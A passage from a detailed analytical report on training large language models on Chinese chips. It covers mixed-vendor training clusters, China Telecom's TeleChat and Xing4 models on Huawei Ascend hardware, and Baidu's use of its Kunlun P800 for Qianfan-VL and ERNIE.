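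Labs are interested in mixed runs because many of them own several kinds of chip but not enough of any one kind. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that has 500 Nvidia H100s, 400 Huawei chips and 700 AMD chips and wants to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper estimates that training would take more than ten months on 900 H100s, so no single stock is large enough. At the peak speeds it assumes, the three stocks together equal about 896 H100s.

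Companies build up such collections because they keep their old chips when they buy new ones and often cannot buy enough of one kind at once. Other jobs may also occupy part of a cluster that would otherwise be large enough. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *HetAuto*, a paper from the University of Hong Kong and Meituan, that a run is often impossible without mixing chips. But a lab can use its smaller stocks for inference or experiments, which avoids the losses from mixing. A mixed run therefore makes sense mainly when one model needs more computing than the largest stock can supply.

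### Speed, communication and rounding

When different chips share a training step, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest, and peak speeds don't reliably predict which chips will be slowest. In a test by Qi and colleagues, 16 A100s trained a small model at about 3,400 tokens per second per chip, while 16 Ascend A2s, which appear to be 910Bs, reached about 2,290, although the two chips have nearly the same peak speed. Engineers therefore have to measure each chip's speed on the model they want to train.

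Chips of different makes also cannot exchange data directly through their usual software. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, and Huawei's, HCCL, each work only with their own maker's chips. Engineers can instead use a general library such as Gloo, which copies the data into the server's main memory, sends it over the network and copies it into the receiving chip. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that copying to and from main memory took more than 3.8 times as long as copying within the chips' own memory.

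The faster method has the network cards read and write the chips' memory directly. It does this only between chips of different makes, and leaves traffic within each make to the vendor's own library. In tests joining Nvidia A800s with chips from three unnamed vendors, it reached 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo. Training throughput rose by only 10% to 20%, because most of the training time for the small models tested went to calculation. Mixing versions of one maker's chip avoids the library problem, and *ETH* (2026) tests this easier case with three versions of the Ascend 910B.

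Rounding is the least studied difficulty. As Ant found, two chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. In *H2*, a 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tang, Li and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four unnamed chips and compared the loss with that on an A100. The average difference ranged from 0.39% to 1.2%, and they accepted anything below 1.5%. This is a loose standard, since DeepSeek kept the loss from its 8-bit training within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. A run of 300 steps is also too short to show whether the differences build up. Xu and colleagues list accuracy as a challenge but work on the other two problems, and Qi and colleagues leave it to future research.

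### Giving each make its own layers

The usual remedy is to connect the different makes through pipeline parallelism. Each make runs its own blocks of consecutive layers, so different makes exchange only the data passed from one block to the next and the gradients passed back. Tensor parallelism, which needs much more communication, is used only among chips of the same make. All copies of a given layer run on one make of chip, so gradients are averaged only within that make.

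The engineers then assign layers in proportion to each group's speed. Suppose a lab wants to train a 60-layer model on two equal-sized groups of chips, each forming one pipeline stage. The fast group takes 1 millisecond per layer to process a small batch forwards and backwards, and the slow group takes 2. If a training step consists of 20 small batches, and sending data between the groups takes no time, then:

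step time = 20 × time of the slower stage + time of the other stage

The last term covers the filling and emptying of the pipeline.

| Layers on fast and slow groups | Time per small batch | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 30 ms and 60 ms | 1,230 ms |
| 40 and 20 | 40 ms and 40 ms | 840 ms |

The uneven split shortens the step by about a third. If the fast group had enough memory, it could train the whole model alone in 1,200 milliseconds per step, slightly faster than the two groups together with an even split.

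Real clusters show the same effect, though less strongly. Xu and colleagues cut the time per step from 507 to 412 milliseconds by dividing the layers unevenly between 128 AMD chips and 640 of another make. Tang and colleagues found that an even division across 1,408 chips of two makes took 26% longer than their best plan.

The links between groups of chips can still slow the run, especially if the groups are in different clusters. Qi and colleagues had only about 10 gigabits per second between clusters. Their software treats each transfer as an extra pipeline stage, so the chips work on other batches while the data is being sent. This made training steps 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

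### When memory and speed do not match

A fast chip may not have enough memory for its share of the layers. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) tested this on the 32-layer model LLaMA 2-7B with two unnamed makes of chip. Make X has 32 gigabytes of memory and make Y has 64. Their specifications match the paper's figures for the BR104P, from the Chinese company Biren, and Huawei's Ascend 910B, respectively.

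Meng and colleagues measured X as about 1.9 times as fast as Y. Dividing the layers to match those speeds put 21 on X and 11 on Y, but X ran out of memory. Putting 8 on X and 24 on Y fit in memory but reached only 55 TFLOPS, compared with 70 for X and 86 for Y when each ran its own layers separately. Mixing the chips was therefore worse than using either one. The exact loss is uncertain because X's 70 TFLOPS is hard to reconcile with the finding that X is faster than Y.

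Engineers can ease the problem in two ways:

- They can have the chips with little memory recompute intermediate results, while the others keep theirs. This costs time only where memory is short.
- They can put the chips with the most memory at the start of the pipeline. The early stages begin new batches before the gradients for earlier ones have come back, so they have to store intermediate results for more batches at once.

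These choices interact with the division of layers and the other forms of parallelism, so engineers use software to search for a good plan. In *TANGRAM*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) estimate that adding a second type of GPU to a 512-GPU cluster multiplies the number of possible plans by about 10¹³. To keep the search manageable, the software rules out most plans in advance. For example, Qi and colleagues consider only plans in which each pipeline stage uses a single type of chip.

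### How much speed is lost

The easiest way to see how much mixing chips slows training is to divide the speed of the mixed run by the combined speeds of the groups when they train separately. A result of 100% means that mixing caused no slowdown.

| Experiment | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Share of combined separate speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 128 AMD, 640 of an unnamed make | 70 billion | 92% |
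| Xu and colleagues | AMD and apparently Ascend, 120 servers | 70 billion | 97% |
| Tang and colleagues | 256 each of four unnamed makes | 100 billion | 77% or 104%, depending on batch size |
| Wang and colleagues | two Nvidia A800 servers, two of another make | 8 billion | about 80% |
| Meng and colleagues | two unnamed makes, memory-limited split | 7 billion | 35% |

*HETHUB*'s summary gives the 97% result alongside its 768-chip cluster, but the detailed results show that the 97% came from the 120-server cluster. Xu and colleagues do not name the second make of chip in that cluster, but they say it uses HCCL, so it is almost certainly Ascend. They got a similar result when they combined Nvidia chips with another make, but on only two servers.

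Tang and colleagues' result of 104% was possible partly because some of the chips had performed badly on their own. One make was fast but had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so when it trained the model alone it had to keep moving data to the server's main memory. In a mixed run, the chips with more memory can take the stages that need it. The result also depended on a batch of 8 million tokens, four times as large as in the separate runs. With the same batch size as in those runs, the figure was 77%. Larger batches spread the pipeline's idle time over more work, but a lab cannot enlarge them indefinitely, because beyond some point the model learns less from each token.

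Even at 104%, the cluster was slow by the standards of leading labs. It processed about 114,000 tokens per second, so training the model on 1 trillion tokens would take more than three months. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s did about ten times as much useful arithmetic per second when they trained V3.

The 80% for Wang and colleagues is calculated from their report that the four-server cluster was 56% faster than two Nvidia servers and 64% faster than two servers of the other make. Doubling the cluster to eight servers increased its speed by at most another 51%. Some of that loss might also occur in a cluster of identical chips, since small models are hard to spread over many servers.

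Qi and colleagues ran the most informative test for Chinese labs, because they name the chips. They trained a model of roughly 20 billion parameters, judging by its dimensions, on 32 H20s, 64 H800s, 128 A100s and 512 Ascend A2s at once. Their plan for dividing the work was 1.57 times as fast as an even division. But the even division had to use the same number of chips in every stage, so the small H20 cluster limited each stage to 32 chips. The comparison shows the value of good planning, but not how much speed the lab lost by mixing chips. The test also lasted only 30 steps, which is enough to measure speed but not to show that a run would stay stable for months.

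Training on a mix of makes can be nearly as fast as training on one. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mixed system reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. AMD's chips are closer to Nvidia's in speed and memory than most Chinese chips are, which makes the work easier to divide between them.

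### FlagScale and FlagOS

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, or BAAI, has built mixed training into FlagScale, its open-source toolkit for large models. In April 2024 it announced that it had trained Aquila2-70B-Expr, an experimental model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of Nvidia chips and chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar.

FlagScale lets users mix chips in two ways. In pipeline mode, they list the number of layers for each stage. For example, a 23-layer model could have two stages of four layers on the first make of chip and three stages of five on the second. In data-parallel mode, each make holds complete copies of the model, and the faster chips process more text per step. This mode avoids dividing the layers unevenly, but chips of different makes have to average their gradients at every step.

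BAAI's announcement omits the number of chips, the number of tokens and the length of the run. BAAI had already published a training scheme for the same model in November 2023, so the mixed run may have been a test or a continuation rather than a full pre-training run. BAAI also classes Nvidia and Iluvatar chips as having the same or compatible architectures, which suggests they were easier to combine than Nvidia and Ascend chips would be. The electronics site ALLPCB reports that three configurations came close to or exceeded the theoretical maximum speed, but without detailed figures this is weak evidence.

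FlagScale is now part of FlagOS, a wider set of software for running models on many makes of chip. According to FlagOS's own overview, a library called FlagGems supplies the operators and a compiler called FlagTree translates programs for different chips. Engineers can therefore reuse much of their code instead of rewriting every operator for each make, though they still have to check that the results agree. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers, but that figure doesn't show how many of them anyone has combined in one training run.

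### Why leading labs may have avoided it

Of the models described here, only Aquila2-70B-Expr belonged to a developer's own model series, and it was not a leading model. The other experiments trained test models mainly to measure speed, including a 140-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Xu and colleagues ran on their 768 chips. Chi and Xu list several recent models trained on domestic chips, including Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS, but do not describe any of them as trained on more than one make. Some may have been, because "domestic chips" could mean several makes. Meituan's engineers helped develop HetAuto, so the company has at least some of the necessary expertise.

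The published tests mainly used dense models, so their results may not hold for mixtures of experts, which many leading Chinese models are. Qi and colleagues explain that the time an expert layer takes depends on where the model sends each token, which makes it harder to divide the work in advance. A mixed run also needs every make of chip to work at once, so a fault in the least reliable one can stop all the others.

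## China Telecom's models, from TeleChat to Xing4

China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet carrier, has moved its large models from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend. Its AI institute trained the original TeleChat on 640 A100s and switched to Ascend for the much larger TeleChat2, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025). In November 2026 the company published a detailed account of Xing4, whose main model it designed around the strengths and weaknesses of the Ascend 910C.

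### TeleChat2 and the 2024 claim

In 2024 the institute announced that it had trained two models on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. TeleChat2-115B is a dense model with 115 billion parameters, and the other, which had no public name, has a trillion. The institute said this showed "total self-sufficiency" in training Chinese language models, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. The institute did not disclose which chips it used for the trillion-parameter model, as Jiang noted in the South China Morning Post article *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained*.

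Wang and colleagues later reported that China Telecom pre-trained TeleChat2-115B on 10 trillion tokens with up to 8,000 Ascend chips in Shanghai, apparently 910Bs. The rule for the size of a training run gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice as many as for DeepSeek's V3. The engineers measured an MFU of 36.3% on 512 chips and 34.1% on 6,144. At the lower rate, the run would take 6,144 910B chips about four months, which is believable.

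The engineers also counted 184 hardware failures during pre-training. The most common identified causes were optical modules (36 failures), which connect the network cables, and high-bandwidth memory (33). In the later part of the run, the cluster was available more than 99% of the time each week, and the longest uninterrupted stretch was 12 days.

Eight thousand chips is far fewer than "tens of thousands". The Chinese press often uses "ten-thousand-card cluster" loosely, including for clusters of about 8,000, so the English wording may be an exaggeration. The larger figure may also have included chips for the trillion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues do not describe that model, so the more ambitious part of the 2024 claim remains undocumented.

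### TeleChat3 and what slowed it down

China Telecom next built a mixture-of-experts series, TeleChat3-MoE, with models of 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the company trained the series on Ascend chips from start to finish with Huawei's MindSpore framework, using 8,192 chips for the largest model. The report does not connect the largest model to the one announced in 2024. It also omits the number of training tokens and the length of the runs, so readers cannot calculate how much training the largest model received.

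Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when they run only very short operators. Training a mixture-of-experts model involves many short operators that send tokens to experts and collect the results, so the chips slowed down during training. Engineers changed the firmware's threshold for lowering the clock speed, which raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 chips.

Another fault resembled those Ant had found when it moved runs between chips. Before one large run, the loss on two hardware platforms diverged even though the forward passes matched. The engineers traced this to a difference in how one framework handled weight decay, a small reduction in the parameters at each update. They also wrote a program that chooses how to divide a model among chips. It cut the tuning work for the 438-billion-parameter model from about seven days to half a day and found a plan that ran as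 fast as the experts' own.

### The 285-billion-parameter model

China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab wrote *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the technical report for the next series, with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The lab had already released a 29-billion-parameter model in September. The main model, Xing4.1-Preview, has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens. Three of its 45 layers are dense. Each of the other 42 has one shared expert that every token uses and 256 other experts, of which each token uses eight.

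The weights were public by 23 November, when Local Model Watch's *Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) described them. The formal launch followed on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026).

China Telecom pre-trained the model on 8,192 "Ascend 910C cards" with MindSpore. Huawei called them 8,192 NPUs, its term for AI processors, in an announcement reported in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). Each is probably a single die rather than a two-die package, because Huawei's software counts dies, and in a test on 1,024 "NPUs" the engineers' settings divided the work into exactly 1,024 parts. If they counted the main cluster the same way, it had 4,096 packages, with a combined peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

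### Why a wider, shallower network suits the 910C

The 910C has separate units for matrix multiplication and for vector work, which means simpler operations on long lists of numbers, such as normalization. The engineers describe its matrix units as strong and its vector units and memory bandwidth as relatively weak, but they give no figures. Based on the usual specifications, a 910C can perform about 235 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and an H800 about 295. The 910C's memory is therefore no slower relative to its arithmetic than the H800's, so the vector units may be the more unusual weakness.

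Every layer adds work that the matrix units cannot do, including normalizing the data, choosing experts and selecting tokens for attention. The engineers compared two designs of similar size:

| | Deeper design | Wider design |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts chosen per token | 6 of 256 | 8 of 256 |
| Training throughput | baseline | about 10% higher |

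The number of layers multiplied by the width of an expert is 92,160 in both designs, so the experts contain about the same number of parameters in total. The wider design has a quarter fewer layers, so it repeats the per-layer vector work fewer times, and its larger matrices use the matrix units more fully. China Telecom had already been moving toward fewer layers, from 96 in TeleChat2-115B to between 45 and 61 in the TeleChat3 models.

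The 10% gain comes from measurements of large-scale training, but the engineers do not give the cluster's size. For inference, they report 20% more throughput when processing prompts and 11% more when generating answers. Those figures come from both simulation and tests on real systems, and the engineers do not separate the two.

They did not repeat the comparison on Nvidia chips, where fewer layers would also save some work, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to Ascend. They also say the wider design preserves the model's quality, but publish no loss curves or test scores for the two designs.

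### Long texts, and a simulated result

Attention takes a lot of computation and memory in very long texts because the model may have to compare each token with hundreds of thousands of earlier ones. Xing4 combines three methods to reduce this load. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the stored information about earlier tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a small indexer to select the most relevant earlier tokens. IndexShare then reuses one layer's selection in other layers.

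The engineers used Huawei's simulation software to estimate the benefit on 32 Ascend 910C chips processing texts of 256,000 tokens. Adding sparse attention to compressed attention made prompt processing 2.67 times as fast, and adding IndexShare raised this to 4.68 times. Generation sped up much less, to 1.18 times and then 1.27 times its original speed. *TeleChat to Xing4* warns that the simulated results may be better than those in real use.

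The relevant figure for Xing4.1-Preview is 2.67, not the 4.68 that Chinese news reports credited to it, because the released preview does not include IndexShare. China Telecom plans to add IndexShare in a later version. Both figures are for inference and do not show how fast the model trained.

### Training without pipeline stages

China Telecom had divided its earlier models into pipeline stages to fit them into memory, which left the chips idle some of the time. With four stages and eight small batches per step, each chip is idle for three of every eleven time slots, or 27% of the time. Interleaving, in which each stage gets several separate blocks of layers instead of one, reduces this idle time but cannot eliminate it.

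For Xing4, the engineers solved the memory problem with hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), which takes advantage of the fast links inside a Huawei supernode:

1. Each chip permanently stores only a slice of the parameters in its care.
2. Just before a layer runs, chips in the same supernode exchange slices so that each has the parameters it needs for the calculation. Afterwards they delete the borrowed slices.
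3. The backward pass repeats this exchange. The chips then add up their gradients, and each keeps only the part that matches its own slice.
4. Different supernodes hold copies of the same parameters. Only the gradients have to cross the slower links between supernodes, where the software combines them into larger transfers.

Sharding is an older idea, but its simplest form spreads the slices over the whole cluster, so chips constantly have to fetch parameters over slow links. Keeping the slices inside a supernode avoids this. While a chip calculates the gradients for one layer, the software also fetches parameters for the next layer and sends off the gradients of the previous one.

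China Telecom combined HSDP with tensor parallelism across four chips and no pipeline, the opposite of DeepSeek's choice on the H800.

The engineers measured the effect on 1,024 chips. Each step processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in total.

| Configuration | Seconds per step | Throughput compared with the plain pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain four-stage pipeline | 36.4 | baseline |
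| Interleaved pipeline | 34.2 | 6% higher |
| HSDP, no pipeline | 31.8 | 14.5% higher |
| HSDP and a faster optimizer | 28.9 | 26% higher |
| The same, with selective recomputation | 26.9 | 35% higher |
| The same, with earlier indexer gradients instead | 24.5 | 49% higher |

HSDP was 14.5% faster than the plain pipeline but only about 7.5% faster than the interleaved one. The smaller figure better reflects China Telecom's progress, since TeleChat3 already used interleaving. Some reports give the larger figure as 16%, apparently from dividing rounded step times of 36 and 31 seconds.

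Removing the pipeline also saved less than expected from the 27% idle time in the example. If the baseline was idle for that share of the time, exchanging parameters or other HSDP overhead must have used up about half of the saving. The engineers did not publish the same comparison for the full cluster of 8,192.

### A faster optimizer and better use of memory

Xing4 uses the Muon optimizer for most of its parameters. Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a unit, whereas a conventional optimizer adjusts every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the gradients and transforms it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. If the averaged matrix is M = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the directions, Muon's update is close to UVᵀ. The software calculates this update with repeated matrix multiplications, which suit the 910C.

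This calculation requires the whole matrix, but sharding leaves each chip with only a slice. In a simple implementation, every chip that holds a slice collects the full matrix, repeats the same calculation and keeps only its own part of the result. The engineers instead assigned each matrix to one chip, which collects the slices from the others, does the calculation once and sends each chip its part of the result. Different matrices are assigned to different chips, so the work is spread out. The change cut the measured step time from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds.

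The engineers then tested two further changes separately, one of which was selective recomputation of intermediate results. The software timed each operator and measured its output size, then kept the set of outputs that would save the most time within the available memory. For example, keeping the output of one operator that trains the indexer takes 193 megabytes and saves 38 milliseconds per layer, while keeping the output of a large matrix multiplication takes 656 megabytes and saves only 16 milliseconds. This reduced the step time to 26.9 seconds.

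The other change was to the indexer, which has its own training signal. The software had been keeping the indexer's intermediate results until the main backward pass. Calculating the indexer's gradients layer by layer freed that memory sooner and cut the step time to 24.5 seconds. The engineers did not report a measurement with both changes together, so the combined saving may differ from the sum of the two.

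Long texts also create uneven workloads, because later tokens must be compared with more earlier tokens. If a text has eight equally long blocks with workloads from 1 to 8, giving two consecutive blocks to each of four chips produces loads of 3, 7, 11 and 15. Pairing the first block with the last, the second with the seventh and so on gives every chip a load of 9. Training samples often contain several documents of different lengths, so the software estimates how much computation each block needs and changes the pairs when that would balance the loads better. The engineers did not measure the speedup from this balancing on its own.

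### Keeping the host processors out of the way

Each server also has ordinary processors, which prepare the data and send instructions to the Ascend chips. If a logging program or another background service is using these processors when the Ascend chips need new instructions, the chips have to wait. Every other chip in the cluster may have to wait too.

The engineers reserved separate processor cores for background services and for training. Within the training cores, they separated the programs that load data from those that issue instructions. For the 285-billion-parameter model, Section 5.2 of *TeleChat to Xing4* reports measured throughput gains of 1% to 2% on 512 chips and 5% to 10% on 8,192.

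A small delay matters more in a large cluster because at least one server is more likely to be late. If each server has a 0.1% chance of a delay in any step, about 3% of steps are delayed in a cluster of 32 servers and about 40% in a cluster of 512. The engineers reported a similar pattern for TeleChat3, where core isolation brought gains of 10% to 15% in large configurations. Section 5.2 gives only these relative gains, not tokens per second, so it doesn't show how fast the full cluster was.

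### What the published figures leave out

The Xing4 engineers explain their methods in more detail than Wang and colleagues did for TeleChat2, but publish less about the training run. They do not give the total number of tokens, the duration, the MFU, the number of faults or any test scores.

The run is still plausible. If China Telecom used 15 trillion tokens, which is typical for a model of this kind, the rule gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the number for DeepSeek's V3. A cluster with the peak speed estimated above would need about 19 days at an MFU of 30%, or 58 days at 10%. The missing figures therefore matter mainly for judging how efficient the training was.

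The step times do not settle this either. At 24.5 seconds per step, the test cluster processed about 171,000 tokens per second. If the chips are single dies, the simple MFU formula gives less than 5% of peak speed, but it greatly undercounts the computation for texts this long. When the engineers timed the operators in one layer's forward pass, three operators for sparse attention and its indexer took 64% of the total time. Training on shorter texts was probably much more efficient.

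The hardware used for post-training is also unclear. The engineers describe one group of chips that generates answers and another that updates the model, but they don't name the chips in either group. In its launch announcement, carried in DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*, China Telecom says the whole training process used Chinese chips and software. A detailed technical account supports the claim about pre-training on Ascend, but only this general statement covers post-training.

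### The livestream and the trillion-parameter run

Chi and Xu reported that in late November 2026 China Telecom broadcast its training control screens for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards. The screens showed a trillion-parameter model in training, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). *TeleChat to Xing4* confirms that China Telecom is training models of this size on Ascend. The broadcast is strong evidence that the company operates a large Ascend cluster, but viewers could not check the speed or quality of the training from the screens.

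量子位, a technology news outlet that helped host the broadcast, also reported the team's claim that tuning had raised its 910Cs from 60% to 93% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same computing power. The team did not name the Nvidia chip or the model used for the comparison, and the percentages are not MFU.

量子位 puts the cluster's availability above 96%. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) reports that it rose from 81.8% when the cluster was new, equivalent to more than four hours of downtime a day, to 99.1% after inspections that found more than 150 potential faults before handover. The figures may cover different periods.

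The trillion-parameter model has had problems that the smaller one did not. At one point its loss was lower than that of the 285-billion-parameter model, yet it did worse on tests, according to 量子位. The team found that the training and inference software gave results that differed by around a hundredth. Differences of that size had not hurt the smaller model. The engineers compared the two programs layer by layer and reduced the difference to less than 8 × 10⁻⁸, after which the test results returned to normal. Some training data that had caused no trouble before also produced spikes in the larger model.

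### How good the model is, and how large

Xing4.1-Preview came third in two rankings published in November 2026 by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. On agent tasks it tied for third with 96.2, 0.4 points behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which led the ranking according to 智东西. The scores on agent tasks are so close that the order means little. On coding it scored 73.3, ten points ahead of the next model. "Flash" usually denotes a developer's smaller and cheaper model, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash is almost exactly the same size as Xing4.1-Preview. The results therefore suggest that China Telecom can compete with Chinese models of similar size, though not necessarily with the largest ones.

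Xing4.1-Preview is smaller than two earlier models trained on Chinese chips. Huawei had already released a version of its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which came out months before Xing4.1-Preview, is more than five times its size. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) incorrectly called Xing4.1-Preview the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology.

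## Baidu and Alibaba: training on chips of their own design

Baidu, the search company, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, design their own chips, while China Telecom and iFlytek rely on Huawei's. Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin makes the Kunlun series, and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head makes the Zhenwu series. Baidu and Alibaba also sell these chips to other companies, so they have a commercial reason to say that they train their own models on them.

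### The 30,000-card Kunlun cluster

At its developer conference in April 2025, Baidu announced that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips, according to a summary by Roadshowing. 数智前线 puts the number at 34,000. Baidu said the cluster of Kunlun P800s could fully train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at once, and let 1,000 customers fine-tune smaller models at the same time.

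The chips' specifications make the claim plausible. At 345 TFLOPS per chip, 30,000 P800s have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ operations per second, five times that of the H800 cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. At an MFU of 30%, they could do the arithmetic of V3's pre-training in about 12 days.

However, Baidu may never have used the whole cluster for one training run. Checking that calculations stay accurate on very large clusters often takes months of expensive testing, according to an article on NetEase. Many of Baidu's chips were probably also in use for other work. By November 2025, the P800 was handling the vast majority of the company's inference, Liu (2025) reported in *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*.

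### ERNIE 4.5 on Nvidia's H800

Baidu calls its main models ERNIE. In June 2025 it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, whose largest language model has 300 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active. Baidu's technical report gives an MFU of 47% for pre-training this model on 2,016 Nvidia H800s. That is slightly higher than DeepSeek's 39% to 44% for V3 on almost the same number of chips, although the two companies may count the computation for attention differently.

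Baidu's developer guide, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, gives a much smaller figure of at least 96 H800s. This is the minimum needed to hold the model in memory, not the number Baidu used to train it. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model and its optimizer take up 4.8 of the 7.7 terabytes of memory on 96 chips. Even at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 47%, those chips would need about two years to train the model on 10 trillion tokens.

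Baidu pre-trained the largest version of ERNIE 4.5 on Nvidia chips, but developers can fine-tune ERNIE 4.5 on Baidu's own Kunlun chips. According to Baidu's quick-start guide, fine-tuning all the parameters requires at least 112 Kunlun P800s with 96 gigabytes of memory each. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, requires only 16.

### Qianfan-VL, Baidu's best-documented Kunlun training

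In September 2025 Baidu's cloud division published *Qianfan-VL*, a paper on three models that process images and text. The models have 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the team trained all three entirely on P800s, using more than 5,000 chips for a single job.

The team did not start from random parameters. It took the language part of the two larger models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and that of the smallest from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and added an existing image encoder called InternViT. Only the adapter that connects the two parts was new. Training then had four stages:

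1. The team trained the adapter on 100 billion tokens and left the other parameters fixed. Without this stage, the loss was unstable early in the next one.
2. It trained all the parameters on 2.66 trillion tokens of general material, mostly image captions and text recognition.
3. It trained them on another 320 billion tokens that emphasized documents, mathematics and other specialist subjects.
4. It finished with 1 billion tokens of instructions and answers.

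For the 70-billion-parameter model, the last three stages took about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far more than light fine-tuning and nearly two fifths as many as V3's pre-training. At an MFU of 30%, 5,000 P800s would need about four weeks to do this. But Meta had already trained the Llama parameters on Nvidia H100s, using roughly five times as much computation. *Qianfan-VL* is therefore good evidence that thousands of Kunlun chips can work together on a long run, but weaker evidence that they can handle the unstable early part of a large model's pre-training.

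The P800 has separate units for communication and matrix multiplication, so exchanging data does not take capacity away from calculations, unlike on the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. Baidu's engineers used this design to start multiplying the first blocks of a matrix while later blocks were still arriving, which cut the time for large operations of this kind by 40%.

*Qianfan-VL* reports a scaling efficiency of over 90%, which normally means that each chip in the large cluster did at least 90% as much work as a chip in a smaller one. This is different from MFU, the share of peak speed used in training. If the small cluster used 20% of its peak speed, a large one with 90% scaling efficiency would use only about 18%. The paper does not give the size of the smaller cluster or the training speed, so outsiders cannot calculate the MFU. The three models are also dense, so training them did not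 test how well the links between Kunlun chips handle the traffic between experts in a model such as ERNIE.

### How much of ERNIE 5.1 Baidu trained on Kunlun

The same month, The Information reported that Baidu was experimenting with training new versions of ERNIE on the P800. Eight months later, Baidu said it had used the chip to train ERNIE 5.1, which it released on 9 May 2026. But ERNIE 5.1 inherited most of its pre-training from ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu probably trained on Nvidia chips.

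ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model with at least a trillion parameters, of which each token uses less than 3%. Baidu trained it from scratch on text, images, audio and video. The account of pre-training in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's ERNIE Team, does not name the chips, but the software points to Nvidia:

- The engineers built their memory allocator on the virtual memory management in Nvidia's CUDA.
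- Tokens travelled between servers through DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library. DeepSeek had written it for Nvidia chips.
- They trained partly in FP8, as they had with ERNIE 4.5, which Baidu trained on H800s.

None of this rules out Kunlun chips for part of the work, such as the separate servers that converted images and sound into tokens.

Baidu designed ERNIE 5.0's training to produce models of several sizes in one run. While training the full model, Baidu also selected smaller versions of it, with fewer layers, fewer experts or fewer experts per token, and trained them on the same data. It could later extract one of these versions as the starting point for a new model. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes a version with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones that performed almost as well as the full model.

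ERNIE 5.1 has about a third of ERNIE 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones, according to i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models*. Given these proportions, Baidu probably made 5.1 from a smaller version of 5.0, which would also explain why it puts 5.1's pre-training cost at only about 6% of that of comparable models. The weights are not public, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*, so outsiders cannot compare the two models' parameter values.

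Accounts of a May 2026 conference also differ on what Baidu claimed about Kunlun. Shen Dou, who heads Baidu's cloud business, announced that a fully domestic Kunlun cluster had completed training of an "important version" of ERNIE 5.1, according to Coinlive, which cites the news service Jin10. Caijing's *百度昆仑芯拟赴港IPO，目标估值约500亿美元* (2026) repeats this wording. Huanqiu reports only that the cluster supported the development of the ERNIE 5.1 series. By July, 数智前线 was referring to "important versions such as ERNIE 5.1", which suggests that Baidu had trained other ERNIE models on Kunlun too, though the earlier accounts do not support that reading.

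An "important version" could be the released model, an intermediate one or a specialized variant. The training could also have been mostly reinforcement learning, which would suit the P800. Generating answers took more than 90% of the time in ERNIE 5.0's reinforcement learning, and Baidu was already running most of its inference on the P800.

Coinlive also reports an "effective training rate" of 97% and a scaling efficiency above 85% for clusters of 10,000 cards. If the first figure is the share of time spent on useful training, the cluster lost about 43 minutes a day to faults and restarts. That would be a good result, but Baidu did not say how long the run lasted or how many chips it used.

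Baidu therefore probably used Kunlun chips for a meaningful part of ERNIE 5.1's training after it branched off from 5.0. Baidu has not shown that it pre-trained a leading model on these chips from random parameters.

### Kunlunxin's customers and next chips

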